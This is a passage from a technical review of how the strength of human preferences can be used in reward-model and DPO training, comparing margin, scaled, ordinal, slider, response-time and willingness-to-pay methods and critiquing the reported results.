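The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses which answer a rater preferred in a graded comparison, but not how strongly the rater said they preferred it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested whether using this strength makes a reward model better. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, for which the same people had rated and compared the same answers, so the researchers could also test ratings against comparisons.

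### Losses that use a stated strength or a category

Let d be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The plain loss is log(1 + e^−d), however strong the preference was. Suppose the strength m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". There are two simple ways to include it:

margin loss = log(1 + e^−(d − m))

scaled loss = m × log(1 + e^−d)

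Meta introduced the margin loss with its Llama 2 models, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. The table shows all three losses for a pair that the rater labelled "much better". The number in brackets is how fast the loss falls as d grows, which determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

| Predicted difference d | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
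| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

At a difference of 1, the model has the order right but underestimates the gap. The margin loss is more than twice the scaled loss there, but both push the scores apart about equally hard. At a difference of 3, the margin loss still pushes ten times as hard as the plain loss. The scaled loss pushes hardest when the model has the order badly wrong. Wang and colleagues worry that a margin loss as high as 2.13 on a correct prediction could lead the model away from that prediction. But on this pair the margin loss can only push the scores further apart in the right direction, so any harm would have to come from other pairs.

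Multiplying a loss by three has the same effect as including the comparison three times. Suppose 75% of raters find A much better than B and 25% find B slightly better. The plain loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 3, or 1.10. The scaled loss is lowest at ln 9, or 2.20, because each "much better" counts three times. The scaled loss therefore uses the strength of a preference to weight the comparison, not to specify how far apart the scores should be.

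A third option is to convert each preference strength into a probability, called a soft label, such as 95% for the strongest preference, and train the model to predict it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose all these margins, weights and probabilities by hand, without a model of how people pick a label. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that learns the boundaries between labels from the data.

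Suppose the learned boundaries are at differences of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 then corresponds to "slightly better", one between 1.5 and 3 to "better", and anything above 3 to "much better". Mirror-image boundaries cover preferences for the other answer, and the band around zero covers ties. Raters are noisy, so the model gives every label some probability. The probability of a label above a boundary t is

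1 / (1 + e^−(d − t))

At a difference of 1, this gives probabilities of 12% for "much better", 26% for "better", 24% for "slightly better", 20% for a tie and 18% for the other answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the rater chose. For "much better", it is 2.13, the same as the margin loss. The two losses match for the strongest label, where ordinal regression is a margin loss whose margin is the top boundary, but differ for weaker labels. If the rater chose "slightly better" and the model predicts a difference of 6, the margin loss is 0.007 but the ordinal loss is 4.97, because a difference that large should have produced a stronger label.

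Developers can treat ratings of single answers in a similar way. Squared error takes the category numbers as they stand and so assumes equal steps. Rating-based reinforcement learning, a method developed for simulated robots, instead gives each category an interval on the scale of predicted scores, which run from 0 to 1. For a score R and an interval from a to b, the probability of the category is proportional to

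exp(−k × (R − a) × (R − b))

where k sets how sharply the probabilities change. The product is negative only when R lies inside the interval, so that category gets the highest probability. With three equal intervals and k at 10, a score of 0.5 gives 60% for the middle category and 20% for each of the others. Training maximises the probability of the categories that raters chose. The method places the boundaries so that each category contains the same share of predicted scores as of actual ratings. This avoids the assumption of equal steps, but the spacing then depends on how many good and bad items the raters happened to see.

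### HelpSteer2's ratings and preferences

Annotators hired through the data company Scale AI rated each of two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six preferences, ranging from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better". They couldn't declare a tie, but could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people judged most of the roughly 10,000 pairs.

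The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, a far closer match between formats than in Bansal and colleagues' study. But in that study different people used the two formats, while here each annotator compared two answers immediately after rating them and had a reason to be consistent. Averaging over several annotators and dropping outliers also raised the correlation.

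Comparisons still captured preferences that ratings missed. Among pairs of answers with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. This would be expected if five categories are too coarse to separate similar answers.

Annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength together. Wang and colleagues measured this with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement counts for more the further apart two labels are. It was 0.489 for the raw preferences. They then filtered the data in three steps:

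- They kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and averaged them.
- They removed the 10% of pairs on which even these three were more than two points apart.
- They removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, usually because annotators disagreed about which answer was better.

Kappa rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third. The procedure deletes judgements that disagree, so the rise isn't evidence that people agree about strength of preference. Filtering left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. A developer who collects one judgement per pair can't filter this way and would have to train on labels as noisy as the raw ones.

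### Reward models trained on each format

Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct if it gives the better answer the higher score. The overall result is the average accuracy across four categories. One of these, hard chat, pairs good answers with excellent ones.

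| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Hard chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Regression, then scaled, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The best model trained on ratings alone and the best one trained on comparisons alone differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The margin loss doesn't fit that explanation well, since it also uses the strength of preference but did no better than the plain loss.

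All these gaps are small. If every prompt counted equally, 0.3 points would be nine prompts, and the choice of prompts alone would give each score a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also chose each model's learning rate and saved version by its score on RewardBench itself, which favours lucky runs. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. Extrapolation, which continues the change from the regression model's weights to the combined model's by about another half, gained the same 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues chose how far to extrapolate after trying nearly 30 values.

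The two kinds of model also trained on different amounts of data. The regression models used the ratings for all of the roughly 10,000 prompts, while the Bradley-Terry models used only the pairs left after filtering, about two thirds of the total. Most of the removed pairs were close or disputed, so the experiment can't show how the Bradley-Terry losses perform on such pairs.

The combined model's gain suggests that ratings and comparisons carry different information. To check this, Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and used those in the second stage instead. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so adding a second stage isn't enough by itself to produce the gain. The order of the stages also mattered. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2, possibly because Bradley-Terry scores can lie far outside the range of the ratings, so the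 second stage starts with very large errors.

### Effects on the trained language model

Wang and colleagues also used DPO to train language models directly on the comparisons, with a version of each loss. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two tests in which a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's answers with answers GPT-4 wrote.

| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
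|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Ratings converted to comparisons, plain loss | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Collected comparisons, plain loss | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Collected comparisons, margin loss | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Collected comparisons, scaled loss | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The scores in the last three rows are nearly identical. Their standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points, and their 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend almost 3 points either way. Wang and colleagues consider the scaled version the best, based partly on a third test with 80 two-part questions, but these results provide little support for using the stated strength.

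Collecting comparisons instead of converting ratings made a larger difference, of 7.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena Hard. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the filtered preferences were also more consistent than the ratings (a kappa of 0.878 against 0.791 for helpfulness).

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice of loss. With the reward model that scored 94.1, a model trained with PPO reached 43.8% on AlpacaEval and 58.6% on Arena Hard, while one trained with REINFORCE reached 57.6% and 85.0%.

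### The "wisdom of the crowd" assumption

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of why finer labels should help. It treats each label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first answer. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, a tie 0.5, and so on down to 0. The reward model trains on these numbers as soft labels.

Their central assumption is that the labels are right on average. If 80% of the population prefers the first of two answers, the labels for that pair must average 0.8, whatever scale the annotators use. They name this assumption after the wisdom of the crowd and illustrate it with a competition that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. In it, 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

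The table shows how labels could average 0.8 on three scales if annotators always use the nearest available values.

| Available labels | Labels used | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 from 80%, 0 from 20% | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.01 |

The average is the same in every row, so with unlimited data all three scales would produce the same reward model. With limited data, finer labels help because they vary less around the true share. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit noise. This measure is never higher with the finer scale, which gives a tighter limit on how much worse the reward model can do on new data. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, and including some tied pairs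 also helped.

The theory works only if annotators' labels estimate the share of people who would prefer an answer. An annotator who chooses "slightly better" is normally describing the size of a difference, not guessing how many people would agree. For example, nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with one spelling mistake, but most would call it only slightly better. The label would then be 0.75 when the true share is close to 1, and averaging over more annotators would not correct the error.

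Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This would give the label a definite numerical meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's choices. Even accurate predictions would give the reward model only the information that Bradley-Terry preference rates already provide.

### Learning the boundaries between labels

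Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression on human labels from a seven-step scale that includes a tie. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and measured accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which makes 12 settings for each loss. Their main version uses mirror-image boundaries for the two answers. A second version learns all six boundaries separately, and a third adds up a penalty for every boundary where the predicted difference falls on the wrong side. The table shows their results averaged over the 12 settings.

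| Loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, mirror-image boundaries | 71.1 |
| Scaled | 69.4 |
| Margin | 69.1 |
| Ordinal regression, penalty for every boundary | 68.0 |
| Ordinal regression, separate boundaries | 67.6 |
| Soft labels | 66.8 |

The main version has the best average, but it beat the best of the three older losses in only seven of the 12 settings. The version with separate boundaries did worse than the scaled and margin losses, although it differs from the main version by only three parameters out of billions. A 3.5-point gap from such a small change suggests that much of the variation comes from chance in training. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so they can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

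Afsharrad and colleagues also report that, for one model, ordinal regression reduced the average size of an error by 87% compared with the plain loss. An error occurs when the model scores the worse answer higher, and its size is the difference between the two scores. Most of this reduction could come from the scores being smaller overall. Without a restriction, ordinal regression can lower its loss by enlarging all scores and boundaries together, so they add a penalty on large boundaries, which also keeps the scores small. The plain loss had no such penalty. Dividing all of a model's scores by eight would reduce the size of its errors by 87.5% without changing any ranking. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, fell from 433 to 282.

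Ordinal regression predicts the strength of preferences better than the older losses do. On 448 new pairs, the reward model trained jointly with the boundaries between labels predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with the older losses, those models predicted the exact label at most 16% of the time, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven labels at random.

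The most informative test of graded comparisons by Afsharrad and colleagues was a robustness check in which they moved every training label one step up or down at random. A "better" could become "much better" or "slightly better", but no preference switched to the other answer. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6% on RewardBench and from 65.4% to 64.7% on RM-Bench. Afsharrad and colleagues say the learned boundaries absorbed the errors. Another explanation is that the benchmarks measure only the order of two answers, and the precise strength of a preference adds little to its direction. When they moved only 75% of the labels, RewardBench accuracy was 80.8%, lower than with all of them moved. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as the gains they report for their method.

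### Distributions of scores and noisier prompts

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on comparisons but has it output ratings. The reward model is a language model that assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9 for a given answer. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the probability that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If A is equally likely to get a 5 or a 7, and B a 4 or a 6, A wins in three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. A wide distribution can represent an answer that people disagree about.

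When built on the same 32-billion-parameter language model, reward models trained with this loss were 1.1 to 2.1 points more accurate across several benchmarks than those trained with plain Bradley-Terry. The paper's headline gain of 2.9% to 7.4% comes from a comparison with other published reward models, which differ in training data and size.

The researchers then added absolute judgements. They labelled answers as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put its probability on 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell slightly for three of the four model sizes and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, which came mainly from an AI system with some manual correction.

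Quality labels helped more on role-play conversations, for which the researchers had 31,000 examples with more careful labels. The table shows the average of four measures for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Loss | Role-play data only | With general comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distribution of scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Distribution of scores with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

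Three of the four measures depend on whether the model's top or bottom answer is labelled good or bad, so the test partly rewards learning the labels themselves. Learning the labels is still useful to a developer who wants to discard bad answers, because comparisons give no cut-off for doing so. The margin loss produced a gain of 0.7 to 1.6 points here, but none in the NVIDIA experiment without regression.

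The training loss depends only on which score is higher, so the distance between a 5 and a 6 doesn't affect it. But the final reward is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities. An answer equally likely to score 3 or 7 therefore gets the same reward as one certain to score 5, which is right only if going from 3 to 5 is as valuable as going from 5 to 7.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, address a different problem, that people judge some prompts less consistently than others. Their method learns a number q for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, and replaces the d − m in the margin loss with

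(d − m) / q

With a difference of 1 and a margin of 3, the loss is 2.13 when q is 1, 1.31 when q is 2 and 4.02 when q is 0.5. Falling short of the margin therefore adds less to the loss on a noisy prompt. Most prompts have only one comparison, which is too few to estimate q for each prompt separately. Khorasani and colleagues instead train five preliminary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and test each model's predictions on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network on the results to learn which kinds of prompt tend to have a high q. They caution that q may also reflect other errors in the preliminary models.

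The best version also divides each answer's implied reward by its length. Trained on HelpSteer3, it beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, as judged by a reward model. On AlpacaEval its win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. These gains are larger than those from margins in the NVIDIA experiment, but they can't be attributed to the strength labels alone because this version combines margins with prompt-specific noise and length correction.

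### When strength helps, and whether equal steps are safe

Strength labels helped most clearly when they were used to weight each comparison. In the NVIDIA experiment, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by about a point, whether or not regression came first. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed widely also gained a point. Both methods may work by reducing the influence of annotators' mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so it helps to give slight preferences less weight. This weighting doesn't require the labels to measure accurately how far apart two responses are.

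Margins and soft labels treat the grades as distances, and which steps between grades count as equal depends on the loss. The table compares two sets of example values from Afsharrad and colleagues, using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each into the other's terms.

| Label | Margin | Preference rate at that difference | Soft label | Difference it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 95% | 95% | 2.94 |
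| Better | 2 | 88% | 85% | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 73% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 50% | 65% | 0.62 |

The margins are equally spaced in score, while the soft labels are equally spaced in preference rate. Converted to score, the top step between the soft labels is 2.5 times the bottom one. Both spacings look natural, and the labels give no reason to prefer either. Learning the boundaries removes this choice but requires an assumption about the shape of the raters' noise, and the penalty that keeps the boundaries small can also affect their spacing. Afsharrad and colleagues plot the boundaries during training but don't analyse whether the steps are equal.

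Spacing the labels equally appears to do little harm when ranking two answers to the same prompt, since even moving every label by a step hardly affected accuracy. But bad spacing matters when training improves answers to some prompts at the expense of others, and RewardBench and similar tests would not detect it. NVIDIA's guidelines told annotators to choose "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. If the learned score differences match labels of 1, 2 and 3, a language model can offset the reward lost on one wrong answer by improving the formatting of three others. A developer could test whether this happens by training two models on the same comparisons, with "much better" coded as 3 for one and 10 for the other, and counting the factual errors in each model's answers.

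## Training experiments with direct measures of preference strength

A label such as "much better" has no numerical value until a developer assigns one. Four research projects have tried to learn from the raters themselves how strong each preference is, or at least which preferences are stronger. They asked how much money an improvement is worth, offered a slider, timed raters' choices, or asked which of two preferences is stronger. The money question is the closest to magnitude estimation because raters can enter any number, but the number describes the difference between two answers rather than the quality of one.

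### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum tested their proposal for cardinal feedback by collecting a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Raters saw two answers to a prompt, put the better one on top and typed the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. For part of the data, raters applied magnitude estimation to differences, valuing each improvement relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1.

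Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, made more than 25,000 judgements on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The raters reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than making a plain comparison. Only one person judged each training pair. On a small separate set, agreement between raters was about 67%. The raters earned about $15 an hour plus a bonus for agreeing with each other, which may have encouraged them to guess what the others would say.

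If w is the stated amount, scaled by the rater's standard deviation, and d is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, training minimises

(d − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum call the method CDPO when d comes from the rewards implied by the language model's probabilities, as in DPO. At the start of training, d is zero for every pair, so ordinary DPO pushes the two scores in each pair apart equally hard, while the squared error pushes in proportion to w. It pushes 50 times as hard for an improvement that a rater values at $5 as for one valued at 10 cents. Unlike a margin loss, the squared error also pulls the scores back together once their difference exceeds w.

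Two checks on the data are less convincing than they look. The pooled amounts don't follow a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum present as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model assumes logistic noise in judgements of each pair and doesn't specify how preference strengths vary from pair to pair. CDPO's score differences had 56% less squared error than DPO's when compared with held-out amounts, but a model that had learned only the average amount might have beaten DPO too, because DPO has no target amount at which to stop increasing a difference.

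The paper also prints a randomly chosen example of a high amount, in which a rater valued a proper answer about data structures 6.34 more than one consisting only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The rater's judgement is sensible, but the large gap may come from a damaged file rather than a language model's mistake.

### Three tests of the stated amounts

The first experiment compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge the models as a whole. Raters compared the answers, put a dollar value on each preference and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture of the two. In this set-up, DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, while CDPO favours the model whose wins have the larger total value. If one model has a single win worth $5 and the other has two worth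 $1 each, DPO favours the second and CDPO the first.

CDPO favoured the model that the rater preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These add up to more than 48, presumably because both methods got credit when the rater was indifferent. If so, only CDPO was right in 32 cases and only DPO in four.

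This is good evidence that adding up stated amounts predicts an overall choice better than counting wins. But it is an easy test, because the same person named the amounts and made the overall choice, and could keep all three prompts in mind. Even so, when the two methods picked the same model, the rater preferred the other one in about 10% of cases. Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

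The second experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on simulated preferences. A reward model replaced the human rater. CDPO was trained on the exact differences between its scores, while DPO was trained only on which answer scored higher. When a reward model scored the results, CDPO's average gain over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Exact differences are the best case for CDPO, so the experiment shows how useful preference strength could be without testing how useful people's reports of it are.

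The third experiment trained the same language model on the real judgements. For the table, the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified each held-out pair by whether its answers differed mainly in substance or in style.

| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in the right order | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
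| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO gains on pairs with high stakes and loses on style, which fits the theory. But both methods order the pairs correctly barely more than half the time. The style percentages equal six and five out of nine, so they may come from very few pairs. The paper describes the difference on Arena-Hard as almost 55% more wins, but this is 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost or tied more than 94% of the time. It gives no margin of error for any of these figures.

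The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight β. At a β of 0.1, CDPO and DPO were nearly equal on unweighted accuracy, as the table shows. At 0.01, CDPO reached 65% and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both fell to 34%, well below chance, and the paper doesn't explain why. CDPO was ahead on the weighted measures at all three settings, which is the best argument that including preference strength helps.

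The third experiment also cannot separate the effect of the amounts from that of the loss, because CDPO both adds the amounts and replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. IPO, an existing method, uses a squared error with the same target for every pair, so it would have been the natural control. If CDPO outperformed IPO, the difference would be due to the amounts.

The raters didn't actually pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of economic experiments to argue that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for a rater who exaggerates every amount by the same factor, but not for one who exaggerates only some. For example, raters might name high prices for medical corrections because that seems responsible, when they would really pay more for a well-written letter. With five raters and one judgement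 per pair, such habits could influence thousands of training examples.

### Sliders between two robot trajectories

With a slider, people can show how strongly they prefer one option without giving a number. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used one to teach a robot arm how to serve a drink. Participants watched videos of two movements side by side and moved a handle towards the one they preferred, and the software recorded one of 21 positions from −1 to 1. The alternative, called soft choice, had a button for each movement and a third for "about equal".

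The researchers assume that a person's reward for a movement is a weighted sum of eight features, such as its speed, its maximum height and whether the drink is milk. The slider position then depends on the reward difference between the two movements:

position = (reward difference) / (α × largest possible difference)

The handle's position can't go beyond −1 or 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, is lower for people who move the handle to the end more readily. Suppose the largest possible difference is 10 and the two movements differ by 2. Someone with an α of 1 moves the handle to 0.2, and someone with an α of 0.5 moves it to 0.4. The model adds normally distributed noise and rounds to the nearest position.

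The algorithm updates probabilities instead of minimising a loss. It starts with a range of possible weights and values of α, and after each answer it gives more probability to the combinations that would have made that answer likely. This lets it learn how each person uses the slider, instead of assuming that everyone's answers have the same spread. The method suits a robot with eight features and one user. A reward model for chatbot answers has no short list of features, and a rater's α would be hard to estimate from a few judgements of unrelated prompts.

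The first user study, with 18 people, used randomly chosen pairs to compare the two formats. The second, with 14 people, used pairs that the algorithm predicted would be informative. Participants answered ten questions in each format, then ten more slider questions to test how well the algorithm could predict their answers. They also rated the movement that the algorithm identified as best for them.

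| Measure | Random pairs: slider | Random pairs: soft choice | Informative pairs: slider | Informative pairs: soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of new answers (log-likelihood, higher is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the chosen movement (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The slider was clearly better at predicting new answers, but people liked the resulting movements about equally. Neither difference in the second row is statistically significant. People found soft choice easier and didn't find the slider more expressive. The predictions were poor in absolute terms. Only the slider with informative pairs beat −30.4, the score for giving all 21 positions the same probability, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms.

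Testing on slider answers could favour the slider, much as the test format favoured one reward model over another in Bansal and colleagues' study. Wilde and colleagues therefore repeated the first study's analysis, testing on three slider questions and three soft choices, and the slider still did significantly better. They suggest that the task was too easy for the better predictions to matter, because ten questions in either format were enough to find a movement people liked. Their driving simulation also left little room for improvement. After 20 informative questions, the behaviour learned from soft choices earned 98% of the attainable reward, and the behaviour learned from sliders earned all of it.

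More detailed feedback can thus improve a model of someone's preferences without improving the behaviour the model selects. The extra detail would matter more if the robot had to give up something on one task to do better on another, but this experiment had only one task.

### Response time

People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so a developer could measure strength without asking about it, by recording how long raters take to answer an ordinary comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train reward models on these times.

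Response times from different people aren't directly comparable. Suppose a fast rater takes 4 seconds over a clear choice and 8 over a close one, while a slow rater takes 20 and 40. Ranking all four times together would make the slow rater's clear choice look weaker than the fast rater's close one. Long answers cause the same problem because they take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore rank times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one rater on texts of similar length. They also use only the order of the times, so an 8-second choice counts as weaker than a 4-second one but not as half as strong.

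The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. Suppose a group contains two comparisons. Let d₁ be the score difference in the faster one and d₂ the difference in the slower one, each measured in favour of the answer the rater preferred. The model assigns the observed order the probability

[e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1)] × [e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)]

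The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, which always comes last. It penalises the model for scoring the wrong answer higher. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 1, the probability is 49% and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.72. If the values are swapped, the model still scores the right answer higher in both comparisons, but the loss rises to 1.53 because the differences are in the wrong order. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can include judgements that have no recorded time.

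Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters who worked at different speeds. The table shows how often reward models trained on 50 comparisons predicted new choices correctly. The last row is for a simulated rater who gathers evidence until it is strong enough for a decision, which psychologists call a drift-diffusion process.

| Simulated rater | No times (%) | Times ranked within groups (%) | All times ranked together (%) |
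|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| Bradley-Terry errors | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Using the response times without grouping them was worse than ignoring them. With grouping, the method needed between 61% and 83% of the comparisons to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of them. The gain was smallest for the drift-diffusion rater, whose times were the least reliable measure of preference strength and whose behaviour is best supported by psychological research.

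Real response times brought no improvement over the Bradley-Terry model when they were ranked within each worker's judgements of similar length. The times came from MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers in which four people judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were a poor measure because workers also had to state the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices. A simpler task might give cleaner times, but workers could still answer slowly because they were distracted or quickly because they had not read properly.

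The researchers also tried two other signals from MultiPref in the same loss. Workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, the successor to the benchmark used in the NVIDIA experiment, but this gain is not statistically significant. Agreement among the four workers raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and the model then matched plain Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. A developer with one judgement per pair wouldn't get this saving, because measuring agreement would take several times as many judgements. Agreement also has the same weakness as Bradley-Terry scores, because everyone can agree on a trivial improvement.

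### Preferences over preferences

Psychologists who criticized Stevens often asked people which of two differences was larger, and Reisenzein and Junge measured emotions this way. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) applies the question to AI training. A rater who prefers response A to B and response C to D says which preference is stronger. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so in principle the answers can show whether correcting a drug dose matters more than correcting the spelling in a letter, which comparisons within a single prompt can't show.

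The training loss is Meta's margin loss, except that the margin m is the model's current score difference for the weaker preference. Training pushes the score difference for the stronger preference above m. It treats m as a fixed number, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make m negative. Chittepu and colleagues also keep m between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these steps.

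A preference affects training directly only when it is the stronger one in a pair, so its weight depends on how the pairs are chosen. With random pairing and twice as many pairs as preferences, each preference appears in four pairs on average. The strongest preferences win nearly all four, a typical one wins two, and the weakest win almost none. Random pairing therefore gives strong preferences more weight, much like the scaled loss in the NVIDIA experiment. Iterative sampling instead compares every preference with the same number of weaker ones, so all get equal weight.

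No human judged the strength of a preference in the training data. For the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used scores that AI models had given to answers in UltraFeedback, and counted the preference with the larger score difference as the stronger one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO and several variants of it. The win rates against plain DPO in the table come from another AI judge, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

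| Training | Accuracy on new pairs (%) | Win rate against plain DPO (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | | 11.7 |
| Margin from score differences | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Scaled by score differences | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Random sampling led to the best answers, slightly ahead of a margin loss that used the score differences directly. Iterative sampling was far more accurate at predicting which answer in a pair was better, but it did not lead to better answers. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to iterative sampling improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

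The gain in accuracy probably has little to do with measuring strength. When the researchers randomly flipped half of the strength labels, which makes them meaningless, the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly. But win rates fell as the share of flipped labels increased, so the labels seem to matter more for answer quality than for accuracy.

In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini directly compared random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences, as a human rater would. The resulting model beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, while the model trained with the margin loss and UltraFeedback's scores beat it 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the first model led the second by only 0.7 points, and each model's margin of error was above one point.

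The question may be harder for people than for an AI model. A rater has to read two prompts and four answers to respond, although Chittepu and colleagues call the question cognitively natural because it needs only a binary choice. For 5,000 preferences and 10,000 pairs of preferences, raters would read 40,000 answers, in addition to the 10,000 they read for the original comparisons. They would also have to compare different kinds of improvement, such as accuracy on one prompt and tone on another. Hagerty and Birnbaum's students could compare differences consistently, but each difference was between two adjectives on a single quality, likeableness.

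### What a test of magnitude estimation would need

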